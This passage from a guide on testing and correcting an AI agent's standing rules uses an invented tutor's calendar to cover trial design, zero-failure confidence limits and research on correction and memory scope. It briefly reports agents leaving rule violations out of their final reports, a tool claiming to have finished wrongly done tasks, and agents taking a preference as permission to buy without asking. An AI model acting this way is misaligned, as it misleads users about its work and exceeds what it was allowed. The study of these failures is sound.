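These studies can't give Ruth the compliance rate for her own rule with her own agent, but she can borrow their methods.

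1. Write down what counts as a pass before running anything, and choose something visible. "Nothing in the calendar starts before ten" will do. "The agent respects my mornings" is too vague to mark.
2. Make the trial safe. Asking for a proposal is safest, but an agent that proposes the right thing may still do the wrong one. Ruth therefore sets up a spare calendar called "Test", sends the emails herself from a second address and tells the agent to book only in that calendar. This instruction is itself only advice, so she also uses dates several months away, where a stray booking would do no harm.
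3. Include different kinds of case. At least one should tempt the agent to break the rule, preferably because the task is impossible otherwise. Another should be a request that the rule allows, because an agent that refuses everything would pass all the other cases.
4. Run each case several times, always in a new chat. The request shouldn't mention the rule or the test.
5. Check what the agent did as well as what it reported. Lee and colleagues found that agents' final reports often left out the violation. Ruth should open the calendar and, if the product shows one, the log of tool calls. The log would reveal, for example, that the agent booked nine o'clock and moved the lesson afterwards.
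6. Count passes separately for each case.

The user should grade the agent's test answers herself, because an AI judge can be too lenient. In a 2025 study that Kutomanov reviews, models tried to follow ten instructions at once. An AI judge passed 66% of the answers, while a program that checked the same requirements exactly passed 21%.

Ruth should also leave the agent alone while it works, as she would on a normal day. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) reports that the harm from an agent's persistence depends partly on whether the user stays involved during a long task. If Ruth answers questions and nudges the agent along during the trial, it could look more obedient than it is when she is teaching.

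Here are her results, which are invented, for the rule as it stands.

| Case | What counts as a pass | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| A parent wants a lesson "some time on Saturday morning" | A booking at ten or later | 5 of 5 |
| The dentist offers nine or half past eleven | A booking at half past eleven | 5 of 5 |
| A parent can only do nine | No booking, and a question to Ruth or a polite refusal | 1 of 5 |
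| A parent asks for eleven | A booking at eleven | 5 of 5 |

The rule covers the first three cases, and the agent passed 11 of those 15 trials, or 73%. That average is misleading because all four failures came from one case. The agent avoids early appointments when it has another way to do the job, but usually accepts one when it doesn't. Ruth's two earlier trials suggested this, and she now has enough evidence to act on, since four failures in five trials would be very unlikely if the agent seldom accepted early appointments in that case.

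To check whether the rule caused the result in the first case, she can switch it off and run that case five more times. If the agent still never books before ten, it probably would have chosen a later time without the rule.

### What a clean result proves

Ruth saw no failures in the ten trials where the agent could finish the job without breaking the rule, but ten passes can't show that it never fails in such cases.

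If the true failure rate is f, the chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 26%, the chance of ten straight passes is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. A rate much above that would make her result very unlikely, while a lower one remains quite possible. Statisticians therefore call 26% the upper limit at 95% confidence. The general formula for a test with no failures is:

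upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all passed | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |

One failure changes the picture considerably. With nine passes in ten, the upper limit rises to 39%.

Small tests are much better at catching rules the agent often breaks than at confirming that it reliably follows a rule. If an agent breaks a rule half the time, five trials have a 97% chance of catching it at least once. If it breaks the rule one time in ten, even ten trials have only a 65% chance. Five trials per case are therefore a sensible start, and if a case fails, Ruth can act on it without running more.

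The limits in the table apply only to cases like the ones she tried. Ten runs of the same email show how the agent handles that email, but they are little evidence of how it would handle one from a parent who writes in a hurry and mentions three different times. Varying the names, dates and phrasing makes the trials more like real requests. The count may also no longer apply if the company later changes the model or its instructions.

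The acceptable failure rate depends on the damage a failure would do. An occasional early lesson is a nuisance, so Ruth might accept ten clean trials and keep checking her calendar. She could not accept a failure rate that could be as high as 26% if each failure meant paying a stranger. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 clean trials, which is too many to run by hand, so an enforced permission rule would be better for payments.

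## Choosing the form of a correction

Ruth's trials showed that her agent usually breaks the ten o'clock rule when nine is the only time available. She can correct this behavior in several ways.

| Form of correction | What it conveys | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the rule's text | What should happen in general | Finding the right words | The model reads the words differently |
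| Object in conversation | That one result was wrong | A few seconds | Nothing stores the objection, or the system guesses the wrong reason for it |
| Label examples | Where the boundary lies, without describing it | Dozens of judgements | Relevant examples are rare, or the user can't see what the system learned |
| Write an exception | One kind of case to leave out | A sentence, and a longer list to maintain | The exception and the main rule conflict |
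| Accept a proposed change | Which of several wordings is right | Reading and comparing | Every proposal is wrong, or the user takes the first one |

An objection without a reason is a label on a single example. An agent told "You shouldn't have booked that" knows which result was wrong, but the fault could be the hour, the day or the pupil. Giving a reason makes the objection closer to a new rule.

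### Labels, rules and prompts compared

A content filter is a simple standing policy, since it applies the same wishes to every new comment. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people with no programming experience, mostly undergraduates, to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments on gun control. Each person first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", which gave the researchers a personal test set. They then spent 15 minutes on each of three methods, in random order:

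- **Labels.** The person marked more comments, and a program learned from the marks. It kept choosing the comments it was least sure about.
- **Rules.** The person listed words and phrases that a comment had to contain, and could add exceptions.
- **Prompts.** The person described the unwanted comments in ordinary language for GPT-4, with examples if they wished.

Precision is the share of removed comments that the person wanted removed. Recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught. F1 combines the two:

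F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives the differences between the finished filters in percentage points. Those marked with an asterisk are too large to attribute to chance.

| | Rules minus labels | Prompts minus labels | Prompts minus rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Precision | +9.7* | +7.4 | −2.3 |
| Recall | −2.7 | +20.5* | +23.2* |
| F1 | +3.6 | +14.1* | +10.5* |

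Accuracy doesn't show the advantage of prompts, because people wanted to remove only about 35 of every 100 comments. A filter that removed nothing would be about 65% accurate.

Prompts were also quicker. On average, people writing prompts reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes, after reading only 53 comments, compared with 127 for rules and 133 for labels. Their prompts hardly improved after that. The other two methods kept improving slowly for the full 15 minutes but never caught up.

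Participants didn't clearly prefer any one method. They found labels easiest when they could recognize an unwanted comment but not describe it, rules easiest for a particular topic or event, and prompts easiest for a general preference they could already put into words. On that basis, Ruth should write out her ten o'clock rule. If she wants the agent to stop sounding sharp with parents who pay late, she may do better to mark a few of its drafts as fine or too sharp.

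All three methods were weak when people tried to refine their filters. People found it harder to narrow their existing categories of unwanted comment than to add new ones, so they tended to add more, and precision levelled off or fell. One participant couldn't get the model to tell a minor insult from a serious attack. Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the filter still let it through. Current models would probably do better than the 2023 version of GPT-4 used in this study. But some participants also struggled to put fine distinctions into words, and a better model only partly solves that.

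The rule system let people write exceptions, such as keeping comments about gun rights that would otherwise match a rule. Wang and colleagues give results only for the whole system and don't show how much the exceptions helped.

### Fixing the error in view

Most people correct a system when they notice a mistake, and judge the correction by whether that mistake goes away. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) tested whether such corrections improve a classifier overall.

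First, 100 crowdworkers judged whether each of 56 words would help a program tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Beside each word, the screen showed the program's scores with and without it. The researchers had invented these scores to see how much people relied on them. People gave their own sense of a word's emotional tone about three times as much weight as the scores.

Then 25 people with some training in machine learning did the same task with a real model trained on 400 reviews. When someone rejected a word, the model retrained without it before showing the next one. The scores on the screen came from 100 other reviews, and the researchers kept another 2,500 for a final test.

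| Reviews used for scoring | F1 before | F1 after 56 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 behind the scores on the screen | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| The 2,500 kept back | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The model improved on the reviews that guided the edits but not on new ones. This is overfitting, in which a change suits the examples at hand but doesn't carry over to others. In a sample of 100 reviews, a word can look useful because of three or four of them. On average, the edits didn't help with new reviews. Performance on those fell slightly, but the drop was small enough to be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the edits did harm.

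Wu and colleagues also ran 97,200 simulations with different data, learning methods and editing strategies, and found no reliable improvement overall. One strategy, close to what an annoyed user does, was to pick the worst mistake, change words until the result for that document was correct, and keep the changes if the on-screen score rose. It did no better than the others.

Wu and colleagues say they are not dismissing interactive machine learning. They tested only one kind of edit, keeping or dropping single words, in simple two-way sorting tasks. Participants had no personal stake in the result and saw a score and some sample phrases, but no explanation of how the model reached its decisions. The model also applied each edit in full instead of treating it as a hint. The researchers hypothesize that other kinds of step-by-step correction have the same weakness.

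A sentence in a custom instructions box covers far more than one word in a classifier, so the numbers don't apply to Ruth's agent, but Ruth could still make the same mistake. "Don't book Saturday lessons at nine" would fix the error she saw but still let the agent book a lesson at half past nine on a Tuesday.

### Why explanatory debugging did better

In the EluciDebug study, people corrected a mail sorter by editing its explanations, and the sorter generally improved as they gave more feedback. Wu and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped, because people who understand a model can give it better corrections. They also note that EluciDebug had no separate set of examples for checking progress, so users could have overfitted the sorter without any sign of it.

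The models also differed in how much they had already learned. EluciDebug started with ten labelled messages, whereas the film-review model had 400. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, edits helped slightly when the data set had 500 examples and hurt slightly when it had 5,000.

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to compare the two possibilities. In two experiments, each with 180 crowdworkers, participants reviewed a model's decisions on whether 20 emails were about hockey or baseball. The model had learned from 16 emails in the first experiment and 200 in the second. Half the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each decision. A third of all participants could correct the model's label, a third could name three words it should use, and a third could give no feedback. The researchers applied the feedback only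 after the sessions.

| Accuracy | Model trained on 16 emails | Model trained on 200 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| After people labelled 20 emails | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| After people suggested words | 86.2% | 95.8% |

Suggested words raised the weak model's accuracy by 9.7 points and the strong model's by 1.4. Seeing the explanations changed the gains by less than 0.2 points. This suggests that the shortage of training data mattered more than the explanations, at least in a task where most people already know that "puck" is a hockey term. EluciDebug gave fuller explanations than three highlighted words and let people see the effect of each edit, which may have helped more.

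Das, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *End-User Feature Labeling*, also found that pointing out telling words helped when a program had few examples. Suggestions from their 43 participants, who had no background in machine learning, consistently improved the learning methods the researchers developed. They also cite earlier work in which labelling a word took people about a fifth as long as labelling a whole document.

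A language model is trained on a vast amount of text but starts with almost no information about Ruth, so her first few corrections may help a lot, as early corrections did for the model that had seen 16 emails. Her tenth adjustment to a rule that already works most of the time is more likely to fix one case and break another. No study cited here has tested this with agents.

### Explanations without a way to respond

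Smith-Renner and colleagues mainly studied how people felt about the models. With the weak model, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while the chance to give feedback had the opposite effect. The worst combination was therefore an explanation with no way to respond. People's comments suggest they were bothered more by the poor quality the explanations revealed than by being unable to fix it.

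With the strong model, neither explanations nor feedback clearly affected frustration. But people who had to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than people who had neither. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend offering explanations and feedback together. In an agent, that could mean letting the user correct a saved memory on the same screen that shows the agent used it.

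Many participants also expected the model to learn when it had no way to. Of the 60 people in the first experiment who could not give feedback, 53% thought the model would now correctly sort an email it had missorted earlier. One explained that "these programs get better as they function". Ruth could likewise object in a chat and wrongly expect the agent to learn from it.

### Changes that the system proposes

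If people struggle to refine rules, software can draft the changes and leave the decision to them. Kelley, Hankes Drielsma and colleagues (2008) called this user-controllable policy learning. The user and the system share one policy, which the user can read. The user regularly comments on decisions made under it, and the system uses those comments to look for small improvements to suggest. The user can accept some, all or none of them.

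*User-controllable Learning Of Policies*, a patent application by Sadeh-Koniecpol, Cranor and colleagues (2010), describes a program that shows the user its past decisions. In the related patent of the same title, the computer ranks possible variations on the current policy, sends the user suggestions based on the ranking, and changes the policy according to what the user selects. Suppose a phone shares someone's location with colleagues until five o'clock, and the person objects whenever it refuses a request at half past five. The system might suggest changing the limit to six. The person already understands the rest of the policy, so they only have to consider the new time.

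Kelley and colleagues argue that suggestions are easier to use when they come in small steps. Small steps help with understanding but don't prevent overfitting, which still occurred in the film-review study even though participants worked one word at a time.

A language model can propose corrections written in ordinary sentences. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) does this for comment filters. Each filter has a general description, a list of what to catch and a list of what to leave alone. The user picks a mistake, and the model suggests reasons for it. Once the user chooses or edits a reason, the model drafts several changes, each adding or rewriting one item on a list. In the version for YouTube creators, the system highlights each change and estimates how many mistakes it would fix and how many it would introduce. The user can also start from a pattern the system has found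 across several mistakes.

In a test with 16 students, everyone preferred this method to a fully automatic one that used only the comments they had labelled at the start. They found its changes easier to understand and thought their filters worked better. But accuracy was nearly the same. After three rounds of refining the same starting filter, it rose from 57.0% to 63.8% with people involved and to 63.0% without. Wang and colleagues say that the effort the students had put in, or a few memorable examples, may have shaped their impressions. The researchers also noticed that several participants simply fixed the first mistake they saw.

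The researchers then gave the YouTube version to ten creators for three weeks. The creators wanted close control over filters that removed comments from their public channels, but preferred convenience for filters that only helped them find interesting comments. Ruth could likewise read every word of a proposed change to a rule that sends email, but only glance at a change to a rule that sorts newsletters before accepting it.

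Some 2026 systems choose the form of a correction without the user. *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses several language models to write rules for marking private information in documents. One model applies the current rules, another examines the errors and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule, and others write the new text. The system keeps a change only if it raises the score on the current batch of documents. It also tests the rules on separate documents and keeps the version that scores best, which gives some protection against overfitting. One of its rules for legal documents marks "1975" as private but not "on a day in June". MAC did better than each of two other automatic methods in eight of nine comparisons.

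| System | What prompts a change | How the system tests it | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | The user's comments on past decisions | It ranks small variations on the policy | The user |
| Promptimizer | A mistake or pattern the user picks | It counts mistakes fixed and introduced among labelled comments | The user |
| MAC | Errors in labelled documents | The score must rise, and separate documents decide the best version | The software |

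In TellOnce, too, the software decides whether to activate a new check.

MAC learned from 160 documents labelled with the correct answers and used another 16 to choose the best version. That is far more examples than Ruth will ever prepare. For many of her rules, only she can say what the correct answer is, so an automatic score can't replace her approval.

### One correction in three forms

Ruth wants the agent to stop accepting times before ten when nothing later is available. The invented example below shows what she would get from an objection, a rewritten rule and a proposed change.

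She could return to the chat where the agent booked the nine o'clock lesson and type, "You shouldn't have booked that." The agent apologises and cancels the lesson. If it saves a memory, the note might read "Ruth doesn't want Saturday lessons at nine", which is true but leaves out the dentist. If it saves nothing, she will have to object again next time.

She could instead rewrite the rule in her custom instructions: "Don't book anything before 10 a.m., including pupils' lessons. If someone can only do an earlier time, ask me instead of booking it." This takes a few minutes, and she can write the second sentence only because her trials showed when the rule fails.

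The third possibility is a feature like Promptimizer's. Ruth picks the nine o'clock booking and chooses the reason "The agent should have asked me first." The system drafts three additions to the rule and tests each by rerunning her 20 trials, four of which the agent originally failed.

| Proposed addition | Old failures fixed | New failures |
|---|---|---|
| "This includes pupils' lessons." | 1 | 0 |
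| "Never offer lessons on Saturday mornings." | 4 | 5 |
| "If the only time on offer is earlier, don't book it. Ask me." | 4 | 0 |

The second addition causes five new failures because the agent now turns away the parent who wants "some time on Saturday morning" and would be happy with half past ten. The addition would look like a success if the system counted only fixed mistakes.

If her product has no such feature, Ruth can ask the agent for three possible wordings and rerun her trials with each one herself.

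The third addition is the best of the three, but the system chose its wording with these trials in mind, so Ruth tests it on two cases the system didn't use. When the dentist can offer only nine o'clock, the agent asks her, as she hoped. When a music shop offers to deliver a piano stool between eight and ten, the agent also asks her, and she realises she doesn't mind early deliveries. She keeps the new wording and adds an exception: "Deliveries can come at any time."

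## Setting how far one correction applies

On a Saturday, a pupil's father emails Ruth to question her latest invoice. It is his sixth message in the same thread. The agent drafts a reply offering him a discount, and her "Always ask" setting holds the draft. Ruth rejects it and types, "Don't answer this for me."

The agent now has to guess what "this" covers. Ruth could have objected because the email came from a client, concerned money, arrived at a weekend or belonged to a long thread. The agent might apply her correction too broadly and stop confirming lesson times too, or apply it so narrowly that she has to object again when the next parent questions a bill.

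### Sixteen rules from one objection

Suppose only those four features could matter, and the rule Ruth has in mind takes the form "don't answer an email that has all of these features". Each feature is either in the rule or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. They range from a rule with no features, which bars the agent from answering any email, to a rule with all four, which covers only weekend emails from clients about money in long threads. All 16 fit her objection, because the father's email has every feature.

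The agent can narrow down the 16 possible rules with a contrast case, which differs from the original in one respect. For example, it could ask Ruth, "May I answer the same email if it arrives on a Tuesday?" If she says yes, her rule includes the weekend; otherwise it doesn't. Eight of the 16 rules include the weekend, so either answer rules out half of them.

| The same email, except that | May the agent answer? | What follows | Rules left |
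|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives on a Tuesday | No | The weekend doesn't matter | 8 |
| It is the first in its thread | No | The long thread doesn't matter | 4 |
| It asks to move a lesson | Yes | Money matters | 2 |
| It comes from a music shop | Yes | The client matters | 1 |

After four answers, the only rule left is "Don't answer emails from clients about money."

Changing one feature at a time works well here because it splits the rules evenly. If the agent changed both the day and the thread's length, a "no" would leave 4 rules and a "yes" would leave 12. "Yes" would also be the more likely answer if all 16 rules were equally likely.

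### What the calculation assumes

The calculation works only if the list of features is complete, each feature is clearly present or absent, and Ruth answers consistently. It also assumes that her rule applies only when all of its features are present. Suppose she instead wants to handle every email that is from a client or about money. Changing any one feature of the father's email leaves at least one of those two in place, so she says no all four times. The agent then concludes that it should never answer any email. A fifth case with none of the four features would expose the mistake.

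Without that assumption, far more rules are possible. Four features distinguish 16 kinds of email, and a rule could have the agent answer or not answer each kind, which makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules. Ruth's objection and her four answers settle five of the 16 kinds, leaving 2¹¹ = 2,048 rules.

A language model has no fixed list of features, so it could also respond to the father's angry tone, or to the discount in its own draft, which may be all that Ruth disliked. Her answers enter the prompt or a saved memory as text, and the model interprets that text again for each new email instead of crossing candidate rules off a list. Contrast cases make a wrong interpretation less likely, but they can't rule it out as they do in the table.

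The calculation treats all 16 rules as equally likely, but the model can use general knowledge to guess that people care more about money than about the length of a thread. Ruth may therefore not need to answer a question about every feature.

The same problem arises with robots. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table. Someone says, "Not there." The person might want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge. If the laptop later moves to the middle of the table, the first rule would allow a glass in the original spot, but the second would still forbid it. The paper uses "reach" to mean the set of situations to which a correction should apply.

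### Lessons from programming by demonstration

Researchers ran into this problem long before language models, when they built programs that learned a task from a person's demonstration. *Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008) draws on three such systems built at least partly at IBM. Lau reports that no technology of this kind had yet been widely adopted and identifies poor usability as a critical barrier.

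SMARTedit, a text editor, learned repetitive edits by a method much like the elimination in the table. With each new example from the user, it ruled out the programs that didn't fit. If the user made a slip, or wanted something the system couldn't express, no program was left, so SMARTedit made no predictions and the user had to start again. Ruth could cause the same problem by answering one contrast case carelessly.

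Lau also notes that people rarely give more than a few examples. SMARTedit's users wanted to correct its guess directly, for instance by changing "set the font size to 12", instead of demonstrating the edit again.

Sheepdog learned computer repairs from recordings of experts. Its problem was more serious, because users could see what a learned procedure would do only by running it. System administrators feared that a procedure might wipe a client's hard disk, and Lau points out that 99% accuracy would not reassure them if the other 1% could be destructive.

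CoScripter recorded web tasks as plain-text steps that people could read and edit. It could still misinterpret a step, do the wrong thing and report that it had finished, and few users watched closely enough to notice.

People also weighed the effort of using these systems against doing the job by hand, and often preferred to do short jobs themselves. Ruth will do the same, so she is unlikely to answer ten questions about a kind of email she gets twice a year. Lau's paper draws on user studies and informal feedback but doesn't count how often each problem occurred, so it can't show which problems did most to discourage people from using the systems.

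Other systems asked the user for more than examples. McDaniel describes an approach where people select important data at key moments, as hints about what the examples leave unclear. APRICOT, a 2024 system that Zhang and colleagues discuss, comes closer to using contrast cases. A language model proposes several preferences that could explain a person's demonstrations. APRICOT then asks the yes-or-no questions likely to be most informative and uses the answers to update the probability of each preference. It needs no fixed list of features because the language model writes the candidate preferences.

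### An early measurement in language models

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, measured overgeneralisation with 100 pieces of feedback, each meant for some situations only. They wrote half themselves and had GPT-4 write the rest. One piece asked for answers to specific Python coding questions to contain only code, with no explanation. They tested each piece of feedback on three kinds of prompt:

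| Kind of prompt | Example | Should the feedback apply? |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | Yes |
| Near-scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | No, though it looks related |
| Out-of-scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | No |

Near-scope prompts serve much the same purpose as Ruth's contrast cases. An agent that mistakes "mentions Python" for "asks for Python code" will handle the Haitian question correctly but may answer the question about Julia with a block of code.

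Their method, C3PO, retrains the model for each piece of feedback. GPT-4 first writes in-scope and near-scope prompts, and the out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection. The model answers all of them as it normally would. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback, which gives an old and a new answer to each in-scope prompt. Training minimises this total, where lower is better:

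loss = preference loss (in-scope) + λ₁ × copying loss (out-of-scope) + λ₂ × copying loss (near-scope)

The preference loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the new answer and less likely to give the old one. For each pair, it is

−log σ( log[P(new answer) ÷ P₀(new answer)] − log[P(old answer) ÷ P₀(old answer)] )

P is the probability that the model now gives an answer, P₀ is the probability before training, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Before training, both P/P₀ ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the new answer and halves that of the old one, the loss falls to −log 0.8, or 0.22.

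The copying loss is −log P(original answer), which rises if the model becomes less likely to give that answer. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training preserves the model's old behaviour on prompts the feedback shouldn't affect.

Stephan and colleagues compared C3PO with simpler methods on prompts not used in training. The results below are for Mistral 7B, a small model. The middle column shows how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, and the column after it shows how much the model's behaviour changed where it should have stayed the same. The overall score is the average of the first measure and one minus the second.

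| Method | Improvement where feedback applies | Change where it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Training with the preference loss only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt made the model follow it best, but also changed its behaviour a lot elsewhere, despite an instruction to apply the feedback only where relevant. Having the model reason first halved the unwanted change but made it much worse at following the feedback where it applied. C3PO cut the unwanted change by 70% and lost about a sixth of the improvement.

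Ruth can't retrain her agent's model, and current models are much stronger than Mistral 7B. GPT-4 also wrote many of the test prompts and scored most of the answers, so the scores partly depend on how it interpreted each rule's scope. Because the feedback was written for limited situations, the study mainly measures whether a model stays within a limit it is given, while an agent told only "Don't answer this for me" must also work out what the limit is.

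### Saved preferences in the wrong place

Newer models still apply saved preferences too widely. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models invented user profiles that included preferences such as a humorous tone or a nickname. People agreed in advance which preferences suited which messages. The models then wrote formal messages, for example to a bank loan officer, and one loan application opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!"

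Yoon and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to use only the preferences that suited the task.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

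Adding one instruction prevented many of the errors with little downside. All ten models could list the saved preferences perfectly when asked, so the errors weren't caused by an inability to find the preferences.

That instruction may help most when the clash is obvious, as with jokes in a loan application. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight newer models on a subtler task. Each of its 1,227 pairs kept the same saved preference and request and changed only the circumstances, so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers. In one pair, a person who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. They have plenty of credit on a wristband in one version, but only enough for coffee from an urn in the other.

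When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and handled both properly in only 4% to 18%. A stricter instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's success from 18% to 27%, but it still used the preference both times in 54% of pairs. Models did better when they only had to choose from four ready-made replies, with seven of the eight getting 54% to 66% of pairs right.

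These figures depend on debatable judgements. In the market example, Claude Opus 5 told the person with little credit to skip the urn and get coffee elsewhere later. Lu and colleagues count that as a failure, but someone who really drinks only hand-poured coffee might agree with the advice. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option with the preference and one without it, which some users would welcome. Another language model judged the written answers.

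A preference may also apply only in part. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) has models decide whether each preference should be ignored, support the task or dominate it. The agent should not use Ruth's preference for cheap printer paper to choose which edition of Schubert to buy, but it could sensibly use it to choose among shops that sell the right edition.

### Deciding first and writing second

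Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, offer an explanation for the gap between choosing and writing. They tested smaller open-weight models on the BenchPreS material and two other sets. Gemma 4 31B rejected 99% of unsuitable preferences when it only had to decide which ones suited a message, but when it had to write the message, it scored 9.4 for leaking them, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher means more leakage.

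Jang and colleagues then compared how strongly models leaned towards "apply" or "suppress" when they only had to decide and when they would also have to write an answer. The models distinguished suitable preferences from unsuitable ones about equally well in both cases, but having to write an answer made them lean more towards "apply" for both kinds.

As a remedy, they tested asking for the decision separately and then giving it to the model along with the writing task. Gemma's leakage score on the formal messages fell to 1.1, and Gemma still used suitable preferences about as well as before. On a broader set of requests, leakage fell only from 8.3 to 5.2.

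This may help explain the mixed result in RLVF, where the model reasoned about the feedback and answered in a single response. For an important email, Ruth could separate the two steps by asking in one chat which of her preferences apply, then pasting the answer into a new chat with her request. She wouldn't want to do this every day, but a company could build the extra step into its agent.

The software that chooses which memories enter the prompt can also cause problems by retrieving notes when none relate to the question, as Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *OP-Bench*. In their tests, adding memory lowered the models' scores for appropriate personalisation by 26% to 61%, and more elaborate memory systems tended to do worse than simple retrieval.

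Sometimes a saved note is too broad. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes an agent whose saved advice was that a lighter or an oven may be needed in tasks that change a substance's state. That advice could lead the agent to use heat when the task is to freeze something. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that, over many conversations, an agent can come to treat a user's preference for fast checkout as permission to buy without asking.

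### Corrections that apply too narrowly

An agent can also save a note that is too narrow to be useful. "Ruth will answer this father's question about his November invoice herself" is accurate, but it won't stop the agent from offering a discount to the next parent.

Very specific notes can do harm. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a programming agent that reused a detailed record of commands from a different kind of task and followed them too closely, so the program failed. A more general note about good practice helped an agent succeed, and the paper concludes that abstract memories transfer better than detailed ones. For much the same reason, "Ruth settles disagreements about bills herself" is more useful than a record of one email.

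Users' feedback often gives an agent little to generalise from. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), participants said they struggled to put a problem into words for a chatbot. When conversations went wrong, some repeated themselves, as in "No, I want you to do what I said earlier". Repeating an instruction may remind the agent of it, but it doesn't show where the instruction should apply.

When an error comes back, Ruth should read the stored rule before rewriting it. If its wording doesn't cover the new email, the rule is too narrow. If it does, the agent probably failed to follow the rule, and broadening it could cause new errors without fixing this one.

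### Broad or narrow when in doubt

Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied how closely a memory had to match a request before it could enter the prompt. With no minimum, memories from unrelated parts of a person's life spoiled the answer in 50% of test cases, and models failed to make full use of relevant memories in 20%. A strict minimum eliminated the first problem, but models then failed to make full use of relevant memories in 97% of cases. When a language model chose the memories, the trade-off was milder, with rates of 31% and 27%. The researchers picked cases likely to cause trouble, so everyday rates may be lower.

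The robot experiments show when each approach works best. Zhang and colleagues simulated 150 sites, each with a hidden rule about which objects the robot could move or where it could put them. For each job, the robot gained a point for an acceptable action, lost a point for a wrong one and scored zero if it did not act.

| What the robot learned from | Average score, new scenes | Average score, mostly repeated scenes |
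|---|---|---|
| Memories of similar scenes | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Inferred rules and patterns, without memories | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Memories for near-identical scenes, a mixture otherwise | 0.57 | 0.70 |

Rules worked better than memories in new scenes but worse in repeated ones. The best method used a memory only when the scene was almost identical. This suggests that an agent should keep both the email that prompted a correction and the general rule drawn from it. However, the simulated scenes were much simpler than Ruth's inbox, and no real people gave feedback.

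This scoring also shows how the penalty for an error should affect the robot's choice. If an action has a probability p of being acceptable, the expected score for taking it is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The robot should therefore act only if p is above 50%.

For Ruth, one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose an unwanted reply to a client would be nine times as bad as an email that waits for her, and let q be the probability that her correction covers a new email. Leaving the email alone is better when 9q is greater than 1 − q, that is, when q exceeds 10%. So if the agent can send replies by itself, a rule that restricts it should be fairly broad. By the same reasoning, a rule that gives it more freedom should be narrow.

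While "Always ask" is on, she can dismiss an unwanted draft in a few seconds, so she can use a narrower rule. She will also see every draft, but she might overlook an email the agent left unanswered. A broad rule should therefore require the agent to tell her when it leaves an email unanswered because of the rule.

### Four steps for one correction

Whichever form of correction Ruth uses, she can reduce the guesswork by giving her reason, stating the scope, naming one exception and answering two or three contrast cases. No study cited here has tested all four steps together, and the evidence differs for each step.

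Ruth starts with the reason: "A wrong word about money could lose me a pupil." Her original objection, like "Not there", gave no reason, so it fitted many rules. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier system, SYNAPSE, that learned preferences from demonstrations paired with explanations and coped well with unfamiliar situations. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

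She then names the scope: "Leave emails to me when a client disputes a bill, on any day and however long the thread." The last two phrases make clear that the day and the thread's length don't matter. She should also check that any saved version keeps the word "client". The instructions for *MAESTRO* (2026), a film-booking assistant, require its model to keep such qualifiers, because dropping one makes a conditional preference unconditional. This is a design precaution, not a test result. The RLVF results show that a model can overstep even a stated limit.

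Her exception is "You may still tell clients when a payment is due." The best evidence for this step comes from C3PO. Training that used only examples of where feedback applied changed unrelated behaviour by 0.52, and adding examples of where it didn't apply reduced the change to 0.15. But C3PO retrained the model on 1,920 of those added examples for each piece of feedback, so one exception in a prompt may do much less.

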